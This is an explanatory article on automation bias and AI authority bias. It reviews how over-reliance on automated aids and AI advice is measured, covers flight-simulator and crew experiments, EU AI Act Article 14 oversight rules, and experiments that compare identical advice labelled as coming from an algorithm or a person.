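# Automation bias and AI authority bias in group decisions: why people over-trust what AI says

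## What automation bias and AI authority bias are, and how they are measured

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. The term comes from aviation research of the 1990s, where the aid was a cockpit alarm or a flight computer. Researchers now also apply it to hospital software that suggests diagnoses, to risk scores that judges consult, and to large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that are trained on text and answer in ordinary language. AI authority bias is the tendency to give the same statement more weight when it comes from an AI than when it comes from a person.

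Both biases can affect group decisions. A colleague may notice a mistake that one person working alone would have accepted. But the group may also stop discussing once it sees the machine's answer, before anyone voices a doubt. Members who all consult the same system also tend to make the same mistakes, so averaging their opinions helps less. An AI agent, an LLM that takes part in a discussion or task through its own messages or actions, can also join the group. It may hold the moderator role, which means running the discussion by prompting, summarising and proposing agreements. Steering is a shift in a group's decision caused by whoever runs the discussion. It can happen without either bias, since a moderator can influence a group by choosing what to summarise, even if no one defers to the moderator's opinion.

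### How the two biases come apart

An insurance clerk shows automation bias by accepting a program's decision on a claim because checking it would mean opening four more files. The clerk may think the program is mediocre, since the bias here doesn't depend on the program's standing. A colleague may believe the program is better than any human assessor, and so give it extra weight as a source, but still open the four files because the firm requires it.

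In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students who had compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students thought AI systems were shallow, weak at mathematics and prone to inventing facts, but they used them heavily because AI is available late at night and nobody judges them for asking. They consulted their teaching assistants less, even though they trusted them more. Eight interviews are enough to show that this pattern exists, but too few to show how common it is.

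In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) asked 153 frequent chatbot users whether they generally trusted a chatbot's answers and whether they double-checked them before acting. About 37% agreed that they trusted the answers, and 67% said they checked them. The correlation between the two was .01 (95% confidence interval -.15 to .17), which rules out a moderate or strong link between reported trust and reported checking. The respondents were mostly young students in technical subjects, the survey measured trust and checking with one question each, and people may well overstate how often they check.

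Studies that record people's decisions find some connection between reported trust and behavior. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of .43 between participants' questionnaire scores for trust in an AI system and how far they followed its recommendations. Trust accounts for only about 18% of the variation in following, leaving much to be explained by effort, time pressure, task difficulty and chance, so a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for a record of what people did. Participants who used more of the underlying evidence tended to trust the system slightly less, and one said they checked because they distrusted it.

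Philosophers have a more precise account of what it means to treat a source as an authority. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper with no experiment, starts from the idea that a source has epistemic authority for someone who reasonably judges it more likely than themselves to reach the right conclusion. It then takes up the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's "pre-emption thesis", which holds that an authority's word replaces a person's own weighing of the evidence, while ordinary testimony only adds to it. Someone who treats an AI as this kind of authority sees no reason to check what it says, so AI authority bias can cause automation bias, though the clerk example shows that there are other causes too.

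Lack and colleagues identify two ingredients in the authority people grant to AI. The first is human-like language, which makes a system seem able to judge and reason. This is not enough, since most people can reason but few are asked to work out a drug dose. People must also believe that the system is more accurate or better informed than they are. *A multilevel framework for AI governance* (2023) describes a mental shortcut, the "machine heuristic", that could produce this belief. Small cues that people are dealing with a machine make them think of accuracy, objectivity and neutrality, whether or not that particular machine has these qualities.

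Authority bias is older than AI. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of passages in news text that trigger biases, counts an appeal to authority as a trigger only when the credential replaces evidence. For example, it counts a nutrition expert's warning of "potentially devastating" effects, but not the same expert's report of a 12% rise in adverse outcomes among 4,200 people. The same distinction applies to AI output. The statement "the model rates this applicant as high risk" relies on the model's authority, while a rating that cites the applicant's missed payments gives the reader evidence to examine.

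### Neighbouring terms

Complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely because one assumes it is working. A pilot who stops scanning the instruments is complacent even on a flight where nothing fails. Automation bias appears later, when someone makes a decision that leaves out evidence. The two overlap when a lapse in monitoring leads someone to miss a fault, and some researchers treat them as one phenomenon.

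Persuasion happens when a message's arguments and evidence change someone's mind. An AI can persuade people who don't know that an AI is involved. Stanford University (2025) described three surveys in which participants read messages in favour of policies such as a carbon tax or a ban on smoking in public. AI had written some of the messages and people the others, and only the text varied. Both kinds moved opinions to a similar degree. This kind of effect does not depend on the AI's authority. *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment in which policy messages shifted the views of more than 1,500 Americans by almost 10 percentage points on average. It made no difference whether the label named an AI or a human expert, although most participants believed the labels. The shift came from the messages' content,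 but anyone who measured only its size could have mistaken it for deference to the AI.

Algorithm appreciation means giving an algorithm's advice more weight than a human's. Algorithm aversion means abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err, even where it outperforms the human alternative. Researchers have found both, with appreciation mainly in numerical prediction tasks. Appreciation is the concept closest to AI authority bias, because the same comparison between algorithmic and human advice reveals both, but the term applies whether or not the extra weight is justified. Some writers also use it for the belief that algorithms are smarter than people, an attitude that may not affect people's decisions.

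An AI label does not always make people trust a statement more. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants gave higher trust ratings to comments with a human label than to comments with an AI label. Experimenters need to measure the label's effect for each kind of task, because they may be wrong if they assume its direction.

### Commission, omission and the two rates of reliance

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice even though other available evidence contradicts it. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, some hospital systems warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations. A doctor makes a commission error by cancelling a drug the patient needs because of a false alarm that the patient's chart would refute. A doctor makes an omission error by prescribing a dangerous combination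 because the system gives no warning. An LLM's summary of a contract can cause both errors at once by misstating one clause and leaving out another.

Researchers measure reliance over a series of cases with two rates. Over-reliance is the share of wrong AI advice that a person or group follows, and under-reliance is the share of correct AI advice that they reject. If an AI errs in 20 of 100 cases, a user who follows 12 of the 20 wrong answers and rejects 8 of the 80 correct ones has an over-reliance rate of 60% and an under-reliance rate of 10%. The rates have different denominators, so a user can be high on both.

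*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, describes a weakness in these counts. Someone who picks a wrong answer unaided, sees the AI give the same answer, and keeps it counts as over-reliant, even though the AI didn't change their answer. Ten of the studies use this traditional count. Another ten use a newer scheme that excludes cases where the first answer and the advice were both right or both wrong, and computes two shares from the rest. "Relative AI reliance" is how often people who were initially wrong switched to correct advice, and "relative self-reliance" is how often people who were initially right kept their answer despite wrong advice. The remaining two studies classify the AI's influence as beneficial or detrimental. Because the field has no agreed metric, over-reliance figures from different studies are hard to compare.

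The newer scheme works only if participants answer before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 studies. Outside the lab, the AI's answer is often on the screen from the start, and people who have already committed to an answer may defend it more strongly. Participants in 20 of the 22 studies were lay people or crowd workers, often doing tasks unrelated to their expertise.

### Weight of advice

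For numerical judgements there is a finer measure. The participant gives a first estimate, sees the advice, and may then revise:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

On the weight-of-advice scale, 0 means a person did not move towards the advice and 1 means they adopted it fully. If a forecaster puts the chance of an event at 40%, sees an AI's forecast of 70% and settles on 55%, they have moved 15 of a possible 30 points, which is a weight of 0.5.

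Unlike simple agreement, the formula takes the participant's starting point into account. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains that a final estimate close to the model's can mean the participant moved a long way or was nearly there already. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes some quirks of the measure. People sometimes move away from the advice, which makes the value negative, or overshoot it, which makes the value greater than 1. The ratio also becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. For example, a forecaster who starts at 40%, receives advice of 41% and ends at 43% scores 3.

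A weight can also indicate how accurate people think the advice is compared with their own judgement. If people weight two estimates in proportion to how precise they think each one is, a weight of *w* means they treat the advice as *w*/(1 − *w*) times as precise as their own estimate. At 0.5 the ratio is 1, so the forecaster above treated the AI as an equal. At 0.8 the ratio is 4. The ratio grows without limit as the weight approaches 1, and at 1 people treat their own estimate as containing no information.

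Whether people give advice too much weight depends on how good the advice is. When an advisor is as accurate as the person being advised and their errors are independent, the best weight is 0.5. People usually give less. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved 32% of the way towards advisors whose descriptions suggested low quality, 37% towards those with neutral descriptions and 48% towards those whose descriptions suggested high quality. Descriptions of the source therefore matter a good deal even when no AI is involved. An AI label that raised the weight of sound advice from 0.37 to 0.48 would, on average, improve the final estimates.

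### When deference is not an error

Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and a person alone in 65, and the person cannot tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. Always following the AI gives 80 correct answers, the most this person can achieve. But over-reliance is then 100%, because the person accepts all 20 wrong answers. Following the AI in a random half of the cases would reduce over-reliance to 50%, but it would also reduce the expected number of correct answers to 72.5. Ignoring the AI would reduce over-reliance to zero and the number of correct answers to 65.

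Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual standard, under which people should follow an AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. They point to a contradiction in the literature. In many experiments, people helped by an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more. But when the same data are sorted by whether the advice was correct, they show people accepting wrong advice, which the usual standard calls over-reliance.

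They address this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and must choose between the person's own answer and the AI's. The lower reference point, the rational baseline, is the score from always using the person's answers or always using the AI's, whichever is better overall. In this example it is 80. The upper one, the rational benchmark, is the best score possible with the available information. The two scores are equal when nothing distinguishes the AI's good answers from its bad ones. But if a visible clue, such as a blurred scan, marks 10 of the AI's 20 errors, and the person's own answer is right in those 10 cases, the benchmark rises to 90.

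Two users can fall short of 90 for different reasons. One never overrides the AI and scores 80. Guo and colleagues call the 10 lost answers reliance loss, because this user follows the AI too often. Another user overrides it 10 times, which is the right number, but picks only 4 of the marked cases and 6 others in which the AI was correct. That user scores 78, and the 12 lost answers are discrimination loss, which comes from following and overriding the AI in the wrong cases. Advice to trust the AI less might help the first user but would not help the second, who needs a better way to tell good answers from bad.

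This distinction changes how published experiments should be read. In one, participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI's help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so consistently better than the participants that their own judgements could add almost nothing. Following it nearly every time was therefore sensible and could not count as a bias.

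### What a study must show

To demonstrate automation bias, a study must show that people ignored usable contrary evidence that was within reach. Showing that they followed a machine that turned out to be wrong is not enough to justify the word "bias". The most convincing design gives one group the evidence with the machine's wrong advice and another group the same evidence without the advice. If the unaided group gets the case right, the evidence was usable. A low rate of checking does not establish bias either. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI-written search summaries click through to the source, but for a trivial question, a sensible person may want only a summary that is usually right.

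To measure AI authority bias, a study must show that people give the same content more weight because they think it came from an AI. Participants see identical words or numbers, randomly labelled "AI" or "person", so a difference in their responses between the labels shows the effect of the source. Even then, giving the AI more weight can be reasonable if it has the better record on the task and participants know it. Lack and colleagues allow that a machine can have legitimate authority within limits that its user understands. Their example is a researcher who has an AI summarise articles already selected, knows that it doesn't verify claims or find missing literature, and checks the summary against the originals.

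### The International AI Safety Report's assessment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, treats automation bias as a risk to human autonomy and defines it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. According to the report, people follow wrong advice either because they overlook the cues that signal an error or because they regard the system as superior to their own judgement. The second reason comes close to AI authority bias, which the report does not treat as a separate phenomenon. Bengio, Clare and colleagues also report that a preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts automation bias.

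Their main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data using suggestions marked as coming from an AI. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort, and those with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected less. The comparison by attitude is weaker evidence because nobody can assign attitudes at random, and neither comparison shows whether participants would have corrected a person's suggestions more readily.

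Bengio and colleagues also cite a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both their texts and their opinions shifted towards its suggestions. They classify this as automation bias, but it could equally be persuasion, unless the writers had contrary evidence and ignored it.

The report finds that automation bias persists with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that evidence from tasks with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. The size and persistence of the effect appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Proposed remedies include greater accountability, "reliance drills" in which organisations test whether staff over-rely on AI, and teaching people how to use AI well. Their usefulness depends heavily on context. People often delegate to an AI to save work, so a rule that makes them do the work anyway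 removes that benefit.

Long-term evidence is limited, and independent researchers have little access to records of how people use these systems in practice. In one clinical study in the report, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by about 6% after three months of AI support. In the example of the 100 cases, the person's unaided score was fixed at 65. If deferring to the AI lowers that score over time, the person also becomes less likely to recognise the AI's next mistake.

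## Pilots and students with an automated aid, alone and in pairs

Much of the early evidence on automation bias comes from one line of research on flying. In the 1990s Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, of NASA's Ames Research Center and later San Francisco State University, studied how people use a flight computer that is usually right. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes five experiments with students. Mosier led related experiments with professional pilots.

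### A monitoring aid that could fail

In the first experiment, 80 undergraduates did eight flight-simulation trials on a desktop computer, each just over eight minutes long. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also watched a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge went into the red. They had ten seconds to respond to a gauge before it went back to normal. The eight trials contained 100 of these events in total.

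Half the students also had a monitoring aid, a panel that announced events and recommended which button to press. The researchers told them that the aid could miss events or give faulty instructions, but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid missed six events and, on another six, gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. The other students had the same events and instruments without the aid, so their results show whether the instruments alone were enough.

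On the six events without a message, the unaided students made 0.18 omission errors (missed events) on average, or 3%, and the aided students made 2.44, or 41%. The aided students also made 3.92 commission errors on average in response to the six wrong instructions, an over-reliance rate of 65%. Only one aided student made no commission errors, and 23% followed all six wrong instructions.

Even so, the aided students did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses to the 100 events, against 83.68 for the unaided students. The table splits these totals by type of event. The figures for the six wrong instructions come from subtracting the other rows from the totals.

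| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events without a message | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid led to about 11 more correct responses where it worked and about 6 fewer where it failed. Removing it would therefore have lowered these students' scores, although Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that the gap between aided and unaided volunteers should alarm people about cockpit design. The scores count every event equally, which an airline would not do, because missing an engine fire is far worse than reporting a waypoint late.

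The twelve events on which the aid failed also seem to have been easy. Unaided students got nearly all of them right, compared with about 82% of the 88 ordinary events. Lenient scoring may be part of the reason, because any button press counted as noticing on the six events without a message. If the aid had failed on harder events, students using it would probably have fallen less far behind the unaided students, who would have missed some of those events too.

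Skitka points out that the aided students performed almost as well as the aid, which was right on 88 events. They did not simply copy it, since they responded correctly to between five and six of its twelve failures and did not respond correctly to about five of the events it got right.

### What the students believed about the aid

These students followed the aid's mistakes even though they believed it failed roughly three times as often as it did. The aid announced 94% of events, and 94% of its instructions were correct, but afterwards the students estimated both figures at about 82% on average.

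The students also knew that the gauges were never wrong, so whenever the aid and the gauges disagreed, the aid had to be at fault. Even great confidence in the aid could not justify following it once a student had noticed a conflict. The errors therefore can't have come from a belief that the aid was infallible. More likely, the students often didn't compare the aid with the gauges, although both were on the same screen.

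Students' opinion of the aid may still have had some influence on their errors. Those who thought the aid had given more wrong instructions made fewer commission errors (a correlation of -.44) and fewer omission errors (-.35). One sentence in Skitka's discussion states the opposite relationship, but the reported correlations are negative. Catching the aid's mistakes could also have shaped students' opinion of it, since those who caught more had more to remember when they filled in the questionnaire.

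Errors were more closely related to how students saw their own job. Those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and waypoints made more commission errors (.66) and omission errors (.44). It is unclear what they gained by handing over that responsibility, since the aided group kept the marker on its target no better than the unaided group and found the session just as difficult.

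### Adding a second crew member

Skitka's second experiment tested whether a second crew member, like the second pilot on an airliner, is an effective safeguard. The 144 students worked in 48 pairs and 48 one-person crews, doing the same flight task over four trials. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions, and the researchers again told the students that the aid could fail but the instruments could not.

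In each pair of students, the pilot worked the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the instruments and worked through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work. The researchers told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

The experiment also varied what the crews were told about checking the aid. A third were told they could check its instructions against the instruments, and another third that they had to. The remaining third also had to check, but were first told about people's tendency to over-rely on such aids, the two kinds of error this causes and how to avoid them. Half of all the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

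On average, crews made 1.85 omission errors out of a possible six. Neither the second person, the training nor the prompt made a significant difference. They made 3.25 commission errors out of six, and here only the training mattered:

| Training | Commission errors out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Told they could check | 3.84 |
| Told they must check | 3.31 |
| Told about automation bias and told to check | 2.59 |

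Explaining the bias reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the usual instructions. The crews who heard the explanation still followed 43% of the aid's wrong instructions, and they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. In the published version of the experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and that pairs and individuals were equally likely to make either kind of error. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is compatible with the experiment, since training didn't eliminate commission errors. The crews flew immediately after the lesson, so the experiment didn't test how long the benefit lasts.

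Skitka doesn't give separate averages for pairs and individuals, so it's hard to estimate how much a second person helped, if at all. Judging by the spread of the scores, an experiment with 48 crews of each kind could easily miss an improvement of half an error, but would probably detect a much larger one. If two people each independently miss 31% of events, the average rate here, they will both miss a given event less than 10% of the time. That would cut omission errors from 1.85 to about 0.6.

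### Why the second person did not help

When two people share a job, their lapses may not be independent. Psychologists use the term "social loafing" for the tendency to make less effort on a shared task than when working alone. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people watched a screen for brief flashes, and groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. But the presence of other people often improves performance on familiar tasks, so there was also reason to expect people to do better together.

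The crew experiment didn't record who looked at which instrument, so it cannot show that anyone loafed. The division of work may also have mattered. The co-pilots had arithmetic to do, and only the pilot could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed a problem had to tell the pilot in time.

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) directly measured whether people checked an automated system's diagnoses. The 36 participants ran a simulated control room for a chemical plant, in which the system diagnosed the state of one reaction chamber after another. To verify a diagnosis, participants had to click open two raw readings, and the computer logged every click. Half of them believed they alone were monitoring the system. The others believed the person at the next desk was monitoring it too, and that only the pair's joint result counted.

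People who thought they were alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, while those with a partner checked 85. People with a partner checked slightly less as the session went on, whereas those working alone checked slightly more. When Cymek and colleagues combined both partners' records, they found that at least one partner had checked each of 125 diagnoses, which was not significantly more than one person managed alone. Two people checking independently at the solo rate would have covered about 137. Because the automated system made no mistakes, the experiment shows that people with a partner checked less, but not whether they would have caught fewer faults.

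*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments in which the system did fail. Participants who shared the task and expected only a team result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners' combined performance was no better than one person's. Participants who shared the task but expected feedback on their own performance checked about as much as people working alone, and their teams outperformed people working alone. Loafing is therefore a plausible explanation for Skitka's crews too, whose members had only a joint result.

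### Professional pilots

Students with a few minutes of practice may behave differently from professional pilots. In a companion to the crew experiment, published in 2001, Mosier and others tested professional pilots in a NASA simulator. Automation bias persisted in these crews too, despite changes to the display and explicit training to verify what the automation was doing. Skitka notes that the simulator study had only two-person crews, with no pilots flying alone for comparison. It therefore doesn't show whether two pilots make more or fewer of these errors than one.

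In an experiment published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. Pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits flew simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they had used the automation were more likely to check it against other cues, and made fewer errors.

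That second result came from an analysis after the fact, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place. The *International AI Safety Report* lists greater accountability among the remedies for automation bias, but this experiment suggests that an organisation may not achieve much by telling people they are accountable.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots, when explaining their decisions, tended to "remember" cues that had not been there but would have fitted the computer's message. This is a reason to be cautious when people say they checked a machine's output, as most chatbot users in Pyae's survey did.

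### Failing to look or looking and discounting

A commission error can happen in two ways. People may act on the machine's message without looking at anything else, which Skitka calls a "short-circuited analysis". Or they may see the contrary evidence and give it too little weight because it doesn't come from the computer. Showing people the contrary evidence should help in the first case but do little in the second.

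In Skitka's last three experiments, participants no longer had to look for the information themselves. In one, 70 students imagined flying a plane, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The students chose between the engines in 18 versions of this scenario, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges (50%, 80% or 90% for each) and whether the nearest airport was close or far away.

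Choosing the computer scored +1 and choosing the gauges scored -1. The average was 0.01, so overall the students favoured neither. When one source was more reliable, most students followed it, whether it was the computer or the gauges. Two similar experiments, about an overheating car engine (69 students) and a nuclear reactor (61 students), gave averages of -0.01 and 0.04.

The average for the plane could hide opposite biases, because the individual scores clustered around two values, -0.33 and +0.33. Skitka suggests that some people lean towards the computer and others towards the gauges. But the design would produce the same two values without anyone going against the evidence, if everyone followed the more reliable source and differed only in how they broke ties. The computer was more reliable in six of the 18 choices, the gauges in six, and they were equal in six. Someone who always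 chose the computer in a tie would follow it 12 times and score +0.33, and someone who always chose the gauges in a tie would score -0.33.

Skitka concludes that the students in the flight task failed to look at the other instruments. The scenarios show that people can weigh a computer's reading fairly against those of other instruments when they can see both. They are weaker evidence about behavior in a simulator, where a message appears suddenly and people have seconds to respond while doing something else. The students in the scenarios had no time pressure, and the researchers had made sure they understood what each source recommended. People who weigh evidence well under those conditions might still discount it when rushed.

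The word "Verify" made no difference in the crew experiment, but failure to look could still be the problem. The prompt appeared beside every instruction, and most instructions were correct, so students may soon have stopped noticing it. It also left all the checking to them, whereas the scenarios supplied the gauge readings.

The students also showed a preference for action. In the reactor scenario, half the students read that the computer recommended a shutdown while the gauges looked normal, and the other half read the reverse. Both groups chose to shut the reactor down in just over two-thirds of their decisions. The preference was stronger when an overheating reactor could release radioactivity. In the car scenario, students tended to stop the car in a safe neighbourhood but not in a dangerous one.

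This makes the results of the flight task harder to interpret, because the aid's wrong instructions were to press a button when the gauges generally indicated no action or a different one. Some of the 3.92 commission errors may therefore reflect a preference for doing something rather than deference to a machine. That preference can't explain the omission errors, since those students did nothing.

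The scenarios also have some bearing on AI authority bias. When the computer and the gauges were equally reliable, students showed no significant preference for the computer, so they gave it no special authority. But the scenarios didn't test whether students would prefer the computer to a person.

### Two separate checks in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name in its rules on human oversight. *Article 14*, the European Commission's text of those rules as amended to July 2026, requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output. In the flight experiments, awareness gave only limited protection. The students in the first experiment knew that the aid could fail and followed it anyway. Crews taught about the bias made fewer commission errors, but no fewer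 omission errors.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that identifies people in camera footage by comparing their faces with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

Under Article 14, both people must confirm the match, and the organisation can't act on it if either refuses, so neither can leave the decision entirely to a colleague. In Skitka's study, by contrast, the pilot and co-pilot watched the same instruments and gave one response between them, so either could leave the watching to the other. In the control-room experiment, a check by one partner counted for both.

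Either person can still confirm a match without looking properly, and knowing that someone else will also check makes this more tempting. Separating the two doesn't remove that temptation. Cymek and colleagues put a partition between their participants and told them not to talk, but those with a partner still checked less than those working alone. In the 2018 experiments, the expectation of individual feedback restored the advantage of two people, but Article 14 doesn't require such feedback.

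The two verifiers may also make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4%. But both start from the same match, and if the same lookalikes deceive both, the figure could be as high as 20%. Article 14 requires separate verification but doesn't state whether one person may see the other's verdict first. An organisation that wants two independent judgements would have to hide each person's verdict from the other until both have decided.

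The rule also has a limit, which is that it can stop only commission errors, such as an organisation acting on a false match. It doesn't help when the system fails to identify someone, because there is then no match to verify.

The requirement for two people does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception covers some of the uses in which a false match could do the most harm, by leading to a wrongful arrest, for example. The other duties in Article 14, including the one on automation bias, have no such exception.

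None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, set 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the group of high-risk systems that includes remote biometric identification. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date. For high-risk AI built into products covered by their own EU safety rules, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

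## The same advice labelled as coming from an AI or a person

The flight experiments never compared a computer's advice with the same advice from a person, so they could not test for AI authority bias. Two papers published before ChatGPT shaped research on this comparison, and their titles seem to contradict each other.

### Identical numbers with two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, and could revise their guess. Half read that this was the average estimate of participants in an earlier experiment, and the other half read that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only averaged the estimates.

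People who saw the algorithm label gave the advice more weight, including in less mechanical tasks. In one, participants forecast the chart positions of pop songs. In another, they predicted how a stranger called Julia or Mike would rate a possible date.

| Task | Participants | Weight of advice, human label | Weight of advice, algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
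| Forecasting songs' chart positions | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predicting a stranger's view of a date | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

The differences of 0.12 to 0.16 are slightly larger than the 0.11 that separated high-quality advisers from neutral ones in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*. The label "algorithm" therefore increased the weight of advice about as much as a good reference does for a human adviser. Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the dating task, and on average the researchers wrongly expected advice labelled as human to carry 0.14 more weight.

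The man in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so relying more on the advice brought people closer to the truth. In a later experiment, 671 people read either that the advice came from one randomly chosen person or that an algorithm had based it on 314 people's estimates. They moved their own estimates 24% of the way towards the person's advice and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's. To be as accurate as possible, they should have moved about halfway towards the person's advice and almost all the way towards the algorithm's, so they favoured the algorithm but still relied on it too little. Most of the advice in these experiments was good, so we can learn little from them about how far people would follow bad advice with the same label.

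### After people see an algorithm err

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) offered people a choice between a statistical model's forecasts and less accurate human ones, with money at stake. The advice therefore differed as well as its source. In the first of their five studies, 361 participants played business school admissions officers and used real application data to predict how each student had later ranked among classmates.

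Some participants first saw the true results for 15 students beside their own forecasts, the model's forecasts or both. Others skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. The bonus was $1 for each chosen forecast within 5 percentiles of the true result.

Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose the model, even if they had seen it forecast better than they did. The model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce participants' confidence in themselves.

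The model's forecasts missed by about 23 percentiles on average, and the participants' own forecasts by about 27. Judging by the bonuses, the model came within 5 percentiles about 18% of the time, against 14% for the participants, a difference of less than one success over 15 students. Participants who had expected near-perfect forecasts had good reason to think less of the model, but not to prefer their own forecasts, which were less accurate.

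Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the experiment with a task in which people ranked American states by number of airline passengers and made errors nearly twice as large as the model's. In the larger of two such studies, with 1,036 participants, even those who had seen the model outperform the human forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not seen it perform. A narrow gap in accuracy therefore can't fully explain this reluctance.

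### How the two results fit together

Logg and colleagues gave participants no record of the algorithm's mistakes. In the 2015 studies, participants who had not seen the model perform also preferred it or were indifferent. Both papers therefore fit the same pattern, in which people start with a fairly high opinion of an algorithm and lower it when they see errors. Logg and colleagues note that later authors often cite the 2015 paper as evidence of a general distrust of algorithms, which it did not find.

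People also choose an algorithm less often when the alternative is their own judgement. Logg and colleagues gave 403 people the airline task without feedback. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the model, but when it was their own, only 66% did. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore attachment to one's own opinion, which also leads people to give less weight to human advice. In a group, a member might side with an AI against a colleague more readily than let the AI correct their own view.

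Expertise also affects how people weigh advice. Logg and colleagues gave the same four questions and the same advice to 301 members of the public and 70 professionals in American national security. One question was whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date. The public gave the advice more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm rather than from people, while the professionals gave it little weight under either label. As a result, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice had the algorithm label. This was one small expert sample, almost entirely male, and it differed from the public in more than expertise. But the review *Advice taking in medical decision making* calls people's tendency to favour their own judgement over advice one of the most consistent findings in the field.

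### Swapped labels on biased answers

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested the effect of labelling systematically biased answers as coming from an AI or a person. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy overall. Half the sets were sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on their answers chose "sad" 65% of the time. Another group of people, who studied answers from the first group, chose it about 55% of the time.

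New participants then judged 300 sets with a partner. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the partner's, and could switch. The partner's answers came from either the program or people. Glickman and Sharot told half the participants the true source and the other half the wrong one, which made four groups of 50.

| Real source of the answers | Stated source | Switched after a disagreement | Rise in participants' own "sad" answers |
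|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | Person | 11.3% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

The AI label almost doubled how often participants switched when the answers came from the program, and nearly tripled it when they came from people. The real source had a much smaller effect. This is strong evidence of AI authority bias, because participants responded so differently to the same kind of answers depending on the label.

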